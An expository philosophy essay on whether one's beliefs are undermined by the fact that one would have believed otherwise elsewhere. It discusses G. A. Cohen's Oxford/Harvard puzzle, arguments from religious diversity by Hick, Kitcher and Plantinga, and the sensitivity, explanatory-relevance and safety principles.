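# Social contingency of belief: does it matter that you would have believed otherwise elsewhere?

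## Cohen's puzzle about Oxford, Harvard and inherited belief

Belief is socially contingent when it depends on where people grew up, where they trained and whom they knew. This is easy to see in religion and politics, where children often end up with views close to their parents', but it also happens in science and philosophy. It is much less clear what a person should do when she notices it in herself. The contingency argument is that you should be less confident in a belief because you would have believed otherwise had you grown up or trained elsewhere. Whatever made the difference, such as a parent's church or a choice of university, is an irrelevant influence, meaning a factor that helped to produce the belief but does not bear on whether it is true.

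Religious forms of the worry go back at least to Montaigne. Recent discussions often start from G. A. Cohen, an Oxford political philosopher who used his own education as the example. *Paradoxes of Conviction* opened his 1996 Gifford Lectures and became the first chapter of his book *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're So Rich?* (2000). Wolff (2011), in a memoir for the British Academy, remarks that Cohen's life and philosophical work were unusually closely connected, and this lecture is a good example.

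In 1961 Cohen could choose between Harvard and Oxford for graduate work in philosophy. Some of his teachers at McGill University in Montreal favoured Harvard, and one told him that Harvard's Willard Van Orman Quine could put Oxford's A. J. Ayer "in his pocket". Cohen had no opinion about which was the better philosopher. He went to Oxford because Europe sounded much more exciting than Massachusetts.

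At Oxford, Cohen learned to ask of any claim whether it was analytic or synthetic. "All bachelors are unmarried" is analytic if anything is, since the meanings of the words are enough to make it true. "All bachelors are tetchy and demanding" might also be true, but that would depend partly on what bachelors are like, so it is synthetic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* (2003) also gives a more cautious definition, on which an analytic truth is one that a person can know just by knowing what the words mean. In the Oxford of 1961, a visitor who announced that reason is tripartite, and then could not say whether that was analytic or synthetic, had lost the argument.

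In the autumn of his second year, Cohen read Quine's "Two Dogmas of Empiricism". Quine denied that any truth is analytic, or true by meaning alone. In his view, every truth depends on the way the world is.

Cohen did not want Quine to be right, but he did not want that wish to settle the matter. So he worked through Quine's arguments with help from replies by H. P. Grice and P. F. Strawson and by Jonathan Bennett, and from work by Hilary Putnam that was more sympathetic to Quine. He decided that the arguments were not good, and more than thirty years later he still thought Quine was wrong.

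Cohen was disturbed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Harvard mostly rejected the distinction, while those who had studied at Oxford mostly accepted it. He could not believe that this was a coincidence, or that the students in each place had reached the local view by reasoning alone. He thought they had found the local arguments more persuasive because of who presented them and because of their relationships with those people. So in some sense he believed in the distinction because he had gone to Oxford, which is no evidence for it. If he kept the belief, he would have to think he had been lucky to pick the right university.

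### The separated twins

The lecture's other main example concerns identical twins who grow up apart. They meet after twenty years, one a devout Presbyterian and the other a devout Roman Catholic. They argue and get nowhere, because each has heard the other's arguments before and knows the replies. They then realize that if they had swapped homes, they would almost certainly have swapped religions. Cohen thinks this should make it harder for both of them to keep believing as before. He also applies the point to himself. He grew up in a communist home and became an uncompromising egalitarian, and he admits that he would be shaken to meet a twin who was raised in a politically moderate home and was relaxed about limited inequality, even if the twin had no new arguments.

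Two Christian sisters give each other no reason to doubt Christianity, so Cohen adds a Jewish triplet to challenge that belief, and then an atheist quadruplet to challenge belief in God as well. Cohen holds that a plausible story about a merely possible twin should challenge a believer as much as a true story would. His argument depends heavily on this claim, because few people have a lost twin.

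When Cohen says "because of her upbringing", he means that upbringing explains why one sister believes the Catholic doctrine and the other its Presbyterian rival. The Catholic twin may still have grounds for her belief and have thought about them. Both sisters may believe what their religions have in common entirely because they drew the right conclusions from their evidence. In an endnote, Cohen allows that upbringing might have made the difference directly, through a father's gruff or kind voice, or by exposing one child to reasons the other never heard.

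Philosophers call the arguments about the papacy and the sacraments first-order evidence, because they bear directly on the question. The discovery about the two homes is higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how well someone has judged the first-order evidence. A defeater is information that removes or weakens a belief's justification. If a wall looks red and you then learn that a red lamp is shining on it, you have a defeater for your belief that the wall is red, although it may still be red. An epistemic peer is someone about as well informed and as good at judging a question as you are. The twins look like peers on the question that divides them, and so do Cohen and a Harvard graduate who has read the same articles. The puzzle is whether higher-order evidence about where a belief came from can be a defeater when the first-order evidence has not changed.

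### The Argument

Cohen turns the examples into a short piece of reasoning, which the Gifford Lectures call simply "the Argument". Here p is the inherited belief and q is a rival to it. In paraphrase:

1. If you know that you have no good reason to prefer p to q, then it is irrational for you to believe p rather than q.
2. You have no good reason to prefer p to q unless you can justifiably think your grounds for p better than other people's grounds for q. (Cohen names this "the Principle".)
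3. Many people who keep the beliefs of their upbringing realise, or would readily come to realise, that upbringing and not better grounds accounts for their believing p while others believe q.
4. So those beliefs are irrational, and the people who hold them are to that extent irrational.

Cohen defends the Principle with a remark about probability. To believe p, you have to think that your grounds make p more likely than not, and they don't if they make p no more likely than the other person's grounds make q. The arithmetic is correct, because if p and q cannot both be true, their probabilities add up to at most 1, so if the two are equal, neither is above one half. But it applies only once somebody has assessed both sets of grounds together. A Catholic who has never come across the Presbyterian case could have a good reason for her belief. The Principle is a problem for people who know about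 the other side and cannot say that its case is weaker, which is why Cohen keeps returning to believers who are reflective and honest.

The conclusion is also stronger than that of the contingency argument, which is only that people should be less confident. The political philosopher Brian Barry, who commented on a draft, thought that people in this position should hold their views tentatively. Martijn Boot, in a reply also titled *Paradoxes of Conviction*, reports that Cohen found this "too modest". Given his premises, Cohen had a point, because someone with no good reason to prefer p to q has no good reason to lean sixty-forty towards p either.

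The result can be called a paradox because its premises look hard to fault but its conclusion contradicts something most of us are confident about. Believing something involves taking yourself to have good reasons for it. Reflective people know how upbringing produces conviction, and they know that upbringing is not a good reason. Yet they keep believing without feeling irrational, and other people do not usually think them irrational either.

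Cohen says he is not sure the Argument is sound. If it is unsound, that is good news, but someone still has to find the faulty premise, and he could not. If it is sound, people are starkly irrational in places where nobody normally notices, and someone still has to explain why.

### Three replies

Cohen considers a reply that he calls the depth solution. A community that believes p usually develops a more sophisticated case for p than outsiders ever see. Catholics can rightly dismiss many attacks on Catholicism as superficial, and Cohen often did the same with attacks on Marxism. So perhaps insiders do have better grounds, and accepting premise 3 would concede too much.

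He thinks this answers an easier question, which is how equally intelligent and open-minded people can end up disagreeing. An observer can say that each group knows its own case best, but that gives the believer little comfort, because she has no reason to think that people on the other side see a shallower case for q than she sees for p. Oxford may well have offered a deeper case for the analytic/synthetic distinction than Harvard did, but Cohen could be fairly sure that Harvard offered a correspondingly deeper case against it.

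A tougher-minded response is to accept the conclusion but confine it to religious and political beliefs, which are heated and suspect anyway. Rational people should drop these beliefs and keep to scientific and technical matters, a policy Cohen calls credal cleansing. He objects, without much confidence, that life without such convictions would be bland, and that irrationality might be better than a dull existence. That may be a reason to put up with irrational beliefs, but it does not show that they are rational. His better objection is that the policy cannot be limited to religion and politics. Belief in the analytic/synthetic distinction, a very dry and theoretical topic, also shows the influence of upbringing, and many casual everyday beliefs would have to go too.

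In Barry's own counterexample, two people see the same play and disagree about how good it is. They may even agree about its merits and faults and differ only on how much each one matters. Since they saw the same play, something in their histories or personalities must explain the difference. Both have reasons for their view and admit that those reasons are not conclusive. Barry sees nothing irrational in this and concludes that Cohen has set the standard of rationality too high.

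Cohen answers that it depends on how the two playgoers explain their disagreement. If each thinks his own judgment or sensibility is generally better, they can comfortably go on disagreeing, but then they are not in the position of the twins. If they agree that neither has better judgment and that only their backgrounds differ, their persistence starts to look peculiar, and the example no longer counts against Cohen. Boot replies that the two explanations can coincide, because one background may train judgment better than another. That is possible, but it does not help the playgoer much unless he has some reason to think his own training was better, and the other playgoer can say the same.

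### Why the round-earth believer escapes

Someone who grew up believing that the earth is round may grant that a flat-earth childhood would have made her a flat-earther. According to Cohen, this need not trouble her, since she can reasonably say that her grounds are overwhelming. She would have believed otherwise, just as the Catholic twin would have, so that fact alone cannot be what undermines a belief. The problem arises when the believer can point to nothing besides her upbringing that separates her from the other side.

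It is less clear what she has to point to. Cohen mentions overwhelming grounds, but also says that in the troubling cases you cannot show "on independent grounds" that the other upbringing was defective. These are different requirements. Photographs from orbit are first-order evidence about the shape of the earth. An independent reason is a reason to trust or distrust your judgment that does not rest on the disputed belief or the arguments for it, such as your teachers' good record on other questions that anyone can check. If strong first-order evidence is enough to escape the puzzle, Cohen could say that he had examined Quine's arguments, found them bad, and escaped in the same way. If only an independent reason will do, even the round-earth believer has to find one, though she probably can.

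The blog post *Meta-Coherence vs. Humble Convictions* (2008) argues that an Oxford philosopher cannot keep believing in the distinction while sincerely granting that Harvard's case is equally strong. If he thinks the reasons on both sides are equally good when weighed impartially, and that each group is simply more familiar with its own, he should stop believing in it at once. Otherwise he would be judging both that the distinction is real and that the evidence fails to support it. But if the evidence really does favour Oxford, he was lucky, much as most people are lucky not to have grown up in a flat-earth cult, and he may keep his belief.

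As a solution, a commenter on the post suggested that the evidence may be good enough for either of two answers without singling out one as best. This is permissivism, the view that one body of evidence can allow more than one rational response. The blogger replied that someone facing two equally supported possibilities should split his confidence between them. But if permissivism is true, the Principle is false as it stands, since a person could rationally believe p without thinking that her grounds are better than everyone else's.

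Boot thinks Cohen should take the "lucky" option. He attacks premise 3, mainly because it describes hardly anyone. Reflective believers think they have better grounds, rather than realising that they lack them. Cohen himself had studied Quine and found him wanting. Boot borrows the philosopher Gerald Gaus's distinction between what first caused a belief and what sustains it now. Reflection may sustain a belief that began with upbringing, and it can also end one. Hume gave up his inherited Presbyterianism, and Kant gave up views of his own after reading Hume.

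This is a correct reading of premise 3, since Cohen did write that believers realise their position or could readily come to realise it. But as Boot sees, the difficulty returns if "realise" is changed to "ought to realise". Boot also weakens his case by conceding that upbringing can shape how people reflect as well as what they believe, including the standards by which they weigh evidence. Cohen read Quine after a year of daily practice, which he enjoyed, in telling analytic claims from synthetic ones. He reached his verdict on Quine by reflection, but his Oxford education had shaped how he reflected. Boot ends up close to Barry's view that the inherited belief can be rational, but that it can't be rational to be free of all reasonable doubt about it.

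Another of Boot's arguments works less well. Harry and Harold both study at Harvard and learn to reject the distinction, while Gerald studies at Oxford and learns to accept it. After reflection, Harold and Gerald keep their views and Harry changes his mind. Boot thinks that Cohen must call Gerald irrational and Harry rational, although they now believe the same thing. But Cohen says explicitly that an origin in upbringing is neither necessary nor sufficient to make a belief irrational. The Argument doesn't imply that Harry is rational, and if a charming visitor from Oxford won him over, he has much the same problem as Gerald.

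### Does place of training go with the view?

Cohen gives no figures for his claim about Harvard and Oxford. The nearest thing to a test is the PhilPapers Surveys, which asked professional philosophers in 2009 and 2020 about the analytic/synthetic distinction, among other things. PhilPapers' *Highest linear correlations* covers 931 faculty members from the 2009 survey. A correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. Rejecting the distinction correlated with American nationality (0.113) and with working outside the United Kingdom (0.115). Both results are in the direction that Cohen's story would predict, but they are tiny. A correlation of 0.115 accounts for a little over 1 per cent of the variation in answers. The correlation with gender was about as large (0.112), and the correlation with describing oneself as a follower of Quine was larger (0.22), as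 one would expect given that Quine rejected the distinction.

Nationality and current employer are different from place of training, and the list has no entry linking region of doctorate to this question. A weaker link could exist, because the list stops at about 0.1 and leaves out some pairs as redundant or trivial. The list does link region of doctorate to other views. Philosophers with Australasian doctorates were more likely to be consequentialists, who judge acts by their results (0.183), and those with British doctorates were more likely to accept disjunctivism, a theory of perception (0.178).

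These surveys do not compare Oxford with Harvard. PhilPapers' *Available population samples* reports that only 1,454 of the 3,226 respondents to the first survey named the institution of their doctorate, and it groups those institutions by country. PhilPapers' *Survey questions* lists country of PhD institution among the background information for 2020, but country is too coarse a unit for a claim about two departments. The surveys also included philosophers of all ages, whereas Cohen was talking about people who trained around 1961. In both surveys, supporters of the analytic-synthetic distinction outnumbered opponents by more than two to one, so Quine's view did not become the majority view of the profession, whatever its influence on Harvard graduates in the 1960s.

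The claim about Cohen's generation therefore rests on his own observation. He was well placed to make it, but he was recalling people he knew, and he names only one philosopher, Gilbert Harman, who rejects the distinction he accepts. The puzzle depends partly on how strong the pattern was. If nine in ten Harvard students of his year came to reject the distinction, Cohen could be fairly sure that he would have done so too. If only six in ten did, he could not be, and the thought that he would have believed otherwise becomes much less troubling. Students already drawn to Quine may also have chosen Harvard for that reason, which would produce a pattern even if the teaching had no effect. Cohen's own case avoids this problem, because he chose Oxford for other reasons and knew little about its philosophy before he arrived.

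The same puzzle arises about AI existential risk, the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. Observers often say that people who rate this risk highly cluster in a few connected networks in the San Francisco Bay Area and Oxford. Suppose a researcher in Berkeley rates it highly but realises she would probably have given it little thought had she trained in another city among other friends. Should she now be less confident, and should a sceptic in that other city, whose lack of worry may also depend on training and friends, be less confident too?

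## Religious diversity and the accident of birth

Cohen's separated twins, one Presbyterian and one Catholic, illustrate the very old observation that most people end up with a religion that is common where they grew up. Joshua White (2016), in *The Epistemology of Enculturation*, finds an early version in the Greek philosopher Xenophanes, who remarked that Ethiopians say their gods are dark and flat-nosed, while Thracians say theirs have blue eyes and red hair. Writers who accept the observation have drawn very different conclusions from it. Montaigne thought it should humble Christians about their reasons for believing, Mill used it to argue for toleration, John Hick for religious pluralism, and Philip Kitcher for disbelief. The observation alone cannot establish all four conclusions, so each writer must be relying on further premises.

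### Montaigne and Mill

Raymond Sebond was a Catalan scholar who died in 1436. According to Cambridge University Library's *Sebond and scepticism*, Montaigne translated his *Natural Theology* because his father asked him to. Some Christians complained that Sebond rested belief on human reason, when they thought only faith and divine grace could give it. In *Apology for Raymond Sebond* (1588), Montaigne partly agrees. He thinks reason may serve faith, but only grace can produce true faith, and he fears that most Christians have not received it.

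Montaigne thinks a faith that came from God would show in people's conduct, yet he finds that Christians compare badly with Muslims and pagans. During the French wars of religion, the two sides even exchanged positions on whether a subject may take up arms against his prince for the sake of religion. Montaigne concludes that his contemporaries receive their religion as other people receive theirs: they happen to live where it is practised, or they respect its age and authorities, or they fear its threats and like its promises. Other witnesses, with similar promises and threats, could have given them the opposite belief. "We are Christians by the same title that we are Perigordians or Germans," writes Montaigne, who came from Périgord in France.

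Montaigne infers that country, custom and fear are the wrong supports for Christianity and can at most assist a faith that God has given. He does not doubt Christianity itself. He can admit how much upbringing shapes people's religion because he assumes that faith has a better source, though he is much less sure that his own faith and his neighbours' faith come from it.

In the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argues against suppressing opinions. He says that people who silence a view because they are sure it is false treat their own certainty as absolute. They often rely on the agreement of "the world", by which each means his own party, sect, church or class. In a passage that White quotes, Mill remarks that such a man is never troubled that the causes that made him "a Churchman in London" (an Anglican) would have made him a Buddhist or a Confucian in Peking.

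Mill asks the Churchman to let the Buddhist speak and to listen to him, but not to leave his church. Mill thinks people earn confidence by seeking out objections, and that someone who has heard the best case against his view may rightly trust his own judgment over that of people who have not. This is good advice for a Churchman who has never met a Buddhist, but it helps Cohen's twins less because they have already heard each other out. But toleration requires only admitting that one might be wrong, so Mill's conclusion holds even if the influence of upbringing should reduce a believer's confidence only slightly.

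### Hick's pluralism

Someone born into a devout Muslim family in Pakistan will very likely be a Muslim, and someone born into a devout Catholic family in Mexico will very likely be a Catholic. In *The Epistemological Challenge of Religious Pluralism* (1997), Hick, a philosopher of religion, says that this gives people reason to look critically at a claim to sole possession of religious truth when their own culture taught it to them, though it does not show that the claim is unjustified.

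He also concludes that the great religions are different human responses to one ultimate reality, a view called pluralism. He reaches it through a dispute with William Alston, who held that people can rationally base beliefs about God on religious experience, much as they base beliefs about the physical world on their senses. But Muslims, Hindus and Buddhists can do the same and reach incompatible beliefs. Alston thought that a Christian with no neutral way of choosing between religions should "sit tight" with the practice that already serves her well.

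Hick replies that if at most one religion is true, then religious experience mostly produces false beliefs, and Alston has to treat Christianity as the sole exception. A person born into a devout Hindu family could use Alston's reasoning to make Hinduism the exception. Even a sound proof of Christianity would not save Alston's principle, since it would also prove that religious experience had led nearly everyone else to false beliefs.

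Hick drops the assumption that only one religion can be right. He distinguishes ultimate reality as it is in itself from that reality as people in different cultures conceive and experience it. Alston objected that most believers take their doctrines to describe the ultimate as it really is, and Hick accepts that they do. A Christian and a Muslim disagree about whether God is triune, but on Hick's view neither doctrine is literally true of ultimate reality. He still treats religious experience as contact with that reality, but gives up much of what believers thought they had learned from it. He also needs the premise that religious experience is broadly trustworthy, which the accident of birth does nothing to support.

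### Kitcher's symmetry argument

Kitcher, a philosopher of science, does not share Hick's trust in religious experience. He argued from diversity to disbelief in *Living with Darwin* (2007) and again in *Life After Faith* (2014). In a passage from the later book, quoted by Piippo (2015), a devout believer imagines having been moved as a small child to an aboriginal Australian community. He would now hold radically different doctrines, perhaps about the Dreamtime, with the same conviction and through the same kinds of process. An interview reproduced in Kazez's *Soft Atheism* (2014) describes the process in more detail. Believers trace their doctrine to a special event long ago, such as a revelation to their ancestors. Later generations hand it down, and novices learn it today.

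The argument can be set out as follows:

1. The world's religious traditions include many doctrines that contradict one another.
2. So most of these doctrines must be false.
3. Believers in the different traditions acquire their doctrines by the same kind of process, in which one generation teaches the next about a revelation or some other special event.
4. So this process mostly produces false doctrines.
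5. No tradition has anything else in its favour that its rivals lack. (This is the symmetry.)
6. So the process does not support any one tradition's doctrines over the others, and nobody should trust them on that basis.

The child who moves to Australia vividly illustrates the third step, that the same process could have given her other doctrines, but she is not part of any of the steps. The argument does not threaten Cohen's round-earth believer, because step 5 is false in that believer's case.

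Step 2 is correct about whole creeds but not about everything in them. The Christian philosopher Alvin Plantinga defends exclusivism, the view that one religion's tenets are true and whatever contradicts them is false. In his review of *Life After Faith*, he points out that incompatible religions may still agree on something important, such as the existence of God. As with Cohen's triplet and quadruplet, diversity is therefore a stronger objection to belief in the Trinity than to belief in some god or other.

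In a 2011 text that White quotes, Kitcher writes that since the traditions are all on a par, "we should trust none of them". In *Life After Faith* he makes the much stronger claim that the doctrines are almost certainly false. The unreliability of the process does not establish this. If a broken thermometer reads 20 degrees, the reading gives us no reason to think either that the temperature is 20 degrees or that it isn't.

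One way to get from distrusting a religious belief to disbelieving it is to count its rivals. In *A Probabilistic Defeater?*, a section of his book *Warranted Christian Belief* (2000), Plantinga discusses an argument of this kind by J. L. Schellenberg. Suppose a Christian thinks her doctrine is five times as likely as each of ten rivals, and no two of the eleven can be true together. Their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so hers is at most 5/15, or one third. She should therefore think her doctrine is probably false, even though she considers it more likely than any of its rivals.

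The number of competing religions counts against each one taken singly. But it does not show that all of them are false, just as the long odds against every ticket in a lottery do not show that nobody will win. To reach that conclusion, Kitcher also needs a reason to think that probably no religion is true, and diversity alone does not give him one.

Plantinga objects that Schellenberg does not say what evidence these probabilities are relative to. A bridge player who picks up all the sevens and eights holds a very improbable hand, but she can rationally believe she holds it because she sees the cards. This reply answers the problem of the ten rivals only if the believer has something comparable to seeing the cards.

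### Would the critic have believed otherwise too?

The beliefs of religious pluralists and sceptics also depend on where they were born. In an essay from which Hick quotes, Plantinga observes that a pluralist born in Madagascar or medieval France probably would not have been a pluralist, but may still be entitled to his pluralism. A university outline titled *Alvin Plantinga* gives the example of someone who rejects anti-Semitism. He would have been an anti-Semite had he been born in Nazi Germany, but we think we have good reasons for rejecting anti-Semitism. In his review, Plantinga applies the same point to Kitcher, who would not have held his sceptical views about religion had he grown up as an aboriginal Australian.

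This self-application reply defeats any version of the contingency argument that treats "you would have believed otherwise" as a defeater by itself. Anyone who accepted that principle would have to give it up, since they would probably have rejected it had they grown up elsewhere.

Hick answers that the cases differ, because most Christians, Muslims and Hindus hold their view as a result of being raised in it, and pluralists usually do not. That may well be true of Hick and his colleagues, but some people have pluralist or atheist parents. It would be strange if a daughter who held her father's view for his reasons were less justified than he was merely because he came to it later in life.

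Kitcher has a better answer. His argument depends on two claims, that religious traditions conflict and that they spread in much the same way, and not on what people would have believed had they grown up elsewhere. People from any tradition can check both claims. Kitcher might never have thought about them if he had grown up elsewhere, but his evidence for them does not come from his upbringing.

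Plantinga's comparison with philosophy is harder to answer. Platonists, nominalists, Thomists, pragmatists and other philosophers contradict one another about as thoroughly as religious believers do. If conflicting results discredit the process that produces religious doctrines, they also seem to discredit philosophical reflection, which produced Kitcher's conclusion about religion. Kitcher could reply that philosophers should also hold their contested views less firmly. I think he should say this, although it means being less sure of the inference from an unreliable process to general distrust. But that does not restore the believer's confidence, because if she and her critic both rely on doubtful methods, they should both be more cautious.

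### A source that others lack

Plantinga's other reply disputes the symmetry itself. Christians may hold that God has given people a *sensus divinitatis*, John Calvin's term for a natural capacity to apprehend God, and that the Holy Spirit leads some of them to accept what the Bible teaches. If so, Christian belief does not have the same kind of source as belief in Baal, even if the two look alike to an outsider. Plantinga concludes that anyone who says the symmetry is complete has already rejected Christianity, and so cannot use the symmetry as a premise against it.

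In *The Charge of Moral Arbitrariness*, another section of *Warranted Christian Belief*, Plantinga imagines that the police accuse him of stealing a flag. He had a motive and the opportunity, and the mayor claims to have seen him near the house. But he clearly remembers spending the afternoon hiking alone near Mount Baker, sixty miles away. He has no argument that would convince the police, but it isn't arrogant of him to keep believing he is innocent, because he thinks his memory is a source of information that they lack.

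The hiker is surely right to trust his memory, but the police also believe that people can usually remember how they spent an afternoon. They doubt only his honesty, or perhaps his memory on this occasion. Believers and their critics, by contrast, disagree even about whether there is a *sensus divinitatis*.

The analogy also leaves out people with rival beliefs. Suppose ten people each clearly remember being the only person on the mountain that afternoon, and a doctor they all trust tells them that at least nine of the memories are false. One of the ten may have been there, but each would be unwise to stay confident just because the memory feels genuine, since the other nine memories feel just as genuine to the people who have them. A believer who knows about other religions is closer to this position, particularly since Plantinga grants, for the sake of argument, that people in other traditions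 have equally good evidence and an equally strong sense of being right, as far as each can tell from the inside.

Imran Aijaz makes a similar objection using an actual religion, Islam. He argues that Muslims can adopt Plantinga's defence with minor adjustments, and that a reflective Christian who relies on it thereby acquires a defeater for her own belief. In *Religious exclusivism unlimited*, De Ridder defends Plantinga against other critics who say that religious diversity obliges an exclusivist to support her beliefs with significant reasons. He argues that she can use Plantinga's account to reject this demand.

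They differ partly in the kind of standing they want the believer to have. Plantinga holds that if Christianity is true, Christians probably know that it is, even if they can't show it, because God has arranged for them to form the belief in the right way. This doesn't help someone who has noticed that Muslims can say the same about Islam and wants to know how confident she should be. Plantinga denies that his view is circular, because the believer is not offering an argument for her special source. That is fair, but without an argument she has not given herself an independent reason to trust that source over the ones her rivals claim.

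Kitcher can therefore repair the symmetry argument by weakening step 5. He needs to claim only that the believer has no independent reason to think her own tradition's source is better, not that all traditions have equally poor sources, which a Christian will deny. The weaker premise does not presuppose that Christianity is false, and a Christian could accept it. The conclusion is weaker too. The believer should be less confident of the doctrines on which the traditions differ, but she need not think them almost certainly false.

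The believer can still answer this challenge by finding an independent reason to prefer her own religion. Alston described a more favourable scenario in which metaphysical arguments support belief in God and historical evidence favours Christianity over Judaism and Islam, but Hick notes that Alston did not claim this is the actual situation. Plantinga thinks there are arguments for a personal creator that the alternatives cannot match, but these would help Jews and Muslims as much as Christians. Montaigne suggested looking at how believers live, and thought Christians did badly on this test. Hick thinks the great religions seem morally about equal.

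The repaired argument also challenges moral convictions, as Plantinga's best examples show. He is certain that King David acted wickedly when he arranged for Uriah to die in battle after making Uriah's wife pregnant. He knows that some people believe nothing is really right or wrong, that he cannot convince them, and that their view may seem as obvious to them as his does to him, but he sees no reason to waver. One can often find an independent reason to reject a racist's view, because racists tend to rely on false claims about other people that anyone can check. It is much harder to find one against a thoughtful person who denies that anything is wrong. So anyone who accepts the repaired argument has to say either that moral convictions have some support that religious ones lack, or that people should be less sure even that David did wrong, which most of us would find very hard to believe.

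Plantinga himself allows that learning about other religions can lower a believer's confidence, even so far that she no longer knows something she used to know. He adds that it can also send her back to her faith more convinced than before. He treats both as possible effects, and denies that any respectable argument from diversity shows that her doctrines are false or that she is at fault for holding them. The repaired argument shows neither, but it does give her a reason to be less confident, at least until she finds an independent reason to trust her own tradition over the others.

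## What "I would have believed otherwise" does and does not show

Kitcher's argument relied on rival religions as well as the accident of birth. Without the rivals, only a counterfactual remains: had you grown up or trained elsewhere, you would not have believed p. This is a weak premise. Plantinga would not have believed he was born in Michigan had he been born in Madagascar, but he obviously knows where he was born. Bogardus (2013) uses this example in *The Problem Of Contingency For Religious Belief* to show that the counterfactual alone does not imply a loss of knowledge without a further principle.

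Roger White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, distinguishes two ways in which the cause of a belief might discredit it. (He is not the White who wrote the dissertation on enculturation.) An undermining debunker removes a belief's justification when the believer learns of it. A blocking debunker prevents the belief from ever being justified, whether or not the believer learns of it. Suppose a woman believes her brother is innocent only because she cannot bear the alternative. Her wishful thinking is a blocking debunker. If instead she relied on a witness and later hears that the witness was bribed, she loses a justification she had. Cohen's worry is mainly about undermining, since he asks what to believe after noticing the pattern at Oxford and Harvard.

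### Being bound to believe it

People who say "You only believe that because of your upbringing" sometimes mean that the believer was bound to end up with the belief, and that this inevitability discredits it. A child in a village where everyone is Catholic and no other view ever comes up seems a good example.

A belief can be inevitable and still justified. If a school lets nobody leave without working through the proof that the square root of 2 is irrational, its pupils are bound to believe the result, and they are as well justified as anyone could be. The contingency argument also starts from the thought that the believer could have believed something else, so it is odd to object that the belief was inevitable. Both can be true of a child raised in a Catholic village, who was bound to be Catholic given that village but might have grown up in another one. Her belief seems suspicious because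 the village would have made her a Catholic whether or not Catholicism was true.

### Sensitivity and the stuck fuel gauge

A belief is sensitive if, had it been false, the same method would not have led you to hold it. Your belief that the room is at 70 degrees is sensitive if it comes from a working thermometer, because the reading would have been different at another temperature. According to the sensitivity principle, a belief is unjustified if you would still hold it were it false. In the undermining version, the belief loses its justification once you realise that you would still hold it.

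Roger White shows that the principle would leave no belief justified. Take any ordinary belief p, such as that the chemist closes at six, and let q be the claim "p, or I don't believe p".

1. You believe p, and q obviously follows from p, so you believe q as well.
2. For q to be false, p would have to be false while you believed p anyway.
3. In that situation you would still infer q from p. So you would believe q even if it were false, and your belief in q is insensitive.
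4. By the sensitivity principle, you are not justified in believing q.
5. If you were justified in believing p, you would also be justified in believing what obviously follows from it, including q.
6. So you are not justified in believing p.

These steps don't rely on any particular fact about the chemist, so they work for every belief. Anyone can follow steps 1 to 3 and see that her belief in q is insensitive, so the undermining version fails too. A defender could reject step 5, but would then have to say that you can be justified in believing that the chemist closes at six without being justified in believing that either it closes at six or you don't believe it does.

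White's example of a stuck fuel gauge helps to explain why the principle is still tempting. A driver thinks her tank is full because the needle points to full, then learns that the needle is stuck there. The reading is no longer evidence that the tank is full, which is enough to explain why she should ignore it. But the needle would also point to full if the tank were empty, and it is natural to give that as the reason. A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. If a working gauge points to full 95 times in 100 when the tank is full and once in 100 when it isn't, the ratio is 95. For the stuck gauge it is 1, so the reading should not change her opinion.

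Insensitivity often goes with a ratio of 1, but not always. Suppose a man posts a card to his sister and a week later believes that it has arrived. If the post had lost the card, he would still believe it had arrived, because nobody would have told him otherwise. His belief is insensitive, but it is also very well supported if the post loses only one card in a thousand.

Cohen's counterfactual differs from the one that tests for sensitivity. To test the gauge, we keep the driver in the same car and imagine the tank empty, whereas Cohen keeps the facts about meaning the same and imagines himself at Harvard. He might have believed otherwise there even if Oxford's philosophers would never have accepted a false view. Sensitivity is also hard to test in his case. If the analytic/synthetic distinction is real, it presumably had to be, so there may be no possible situation in which the belief is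 false. The likelihood ratio does not have this problem, because we can ask how probable Oxford's agreement is on each hypothesis even if we know that one of them is impossible but don't know which.

### When the truth does not explain the belief

Another proposal, the principle of explanatory relevance, is that a belief is suspect when its truth plays no part in explaining why anyone holds it. If you see a fire in the kitchen, the fire helps explain why you believe it is there. But if you believe there is a fire because a fortune-teller picked a certain card, the fire plays no part in explaining your belief, even if there is one.

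Beliefs about the future are a counterexample. Next year's eclipse does not explain why an astronomer predicts it now, since it hasn't happened yet, but her prediction is reasonable. We could amend the principle to allow a common explanation. The motions of the earth and moon explain both the eclipse and, through her observations, her prediction.

Mathematics remains a difficulty for the principle even after this repair. Platonists hold that numbers exist outside space and time and cause nothing. Schechter's *Luck, Rationality, and Explanation* describes the Benacerraf–Field argument, which is roughly that if Platonism is true, nothing can explain why people's mathematical beliefs are mostly correct. Critics treat this as an objection to Platonism, but a Platonist who is more confident of arithmetic than of any theory of explanation will treat it as an objection to the principle.

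In Cohen's case the principle is less threatening than it looks. Studying at Oxford explains why he differs from the Harvard graduates, but the truth may still have played a part in his belief. If the distinction is real, some Oxford philosopher may have noticed this and taught it to others for good reasons. We can't say that the truth explains nothing here unless we know how Oxford philosophers came to hold their view, and we can't learn that from the fact that Cohen would have believed otherwise at Harvard.

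### Safety

A belief is safe if its holder could not easily have been wrong using the same method. Bogardus thinks safety is closer than sensitivity to what Mill and Kitcher had in mind, and it deals well with the Michigan example. Had Plantinga been born in Madagascar, he would have trusted his parents about his birthplace, and they would have told him the truth, so his belief would have been different but still true. Religion seems different, because a Christian must admit that the same trust in her elders could easily have given her beliefs she now considers false.

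Bogardus rejects the argument anyway, for two reasons. He thinks a method can be safe even though something nearly made it unsafe. Suppose you drive home over a sturdy bridge that some teenagers tried to blow up that morning, failing only because their matches were wet. The bridge was safe when you crossed it, although it could easily have been dangerous. Similarly, suppose someone poisoned the world's water with a drug that ruins people's judgment, and a nurse gave you the only antidote at birth. Your judgment is sound, although you would have lost it had you been born elsewhere.

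These cases show that "my method might have gone wrong" does not imply "my method is unsafe". But they stipulate that the driver and the immunised person are in the good case. Cohen is more like a driver who hears that someone has damaged one of the city's two bridges but doesn't know which. That driver has a reason to slow down even if his bridge is safe.

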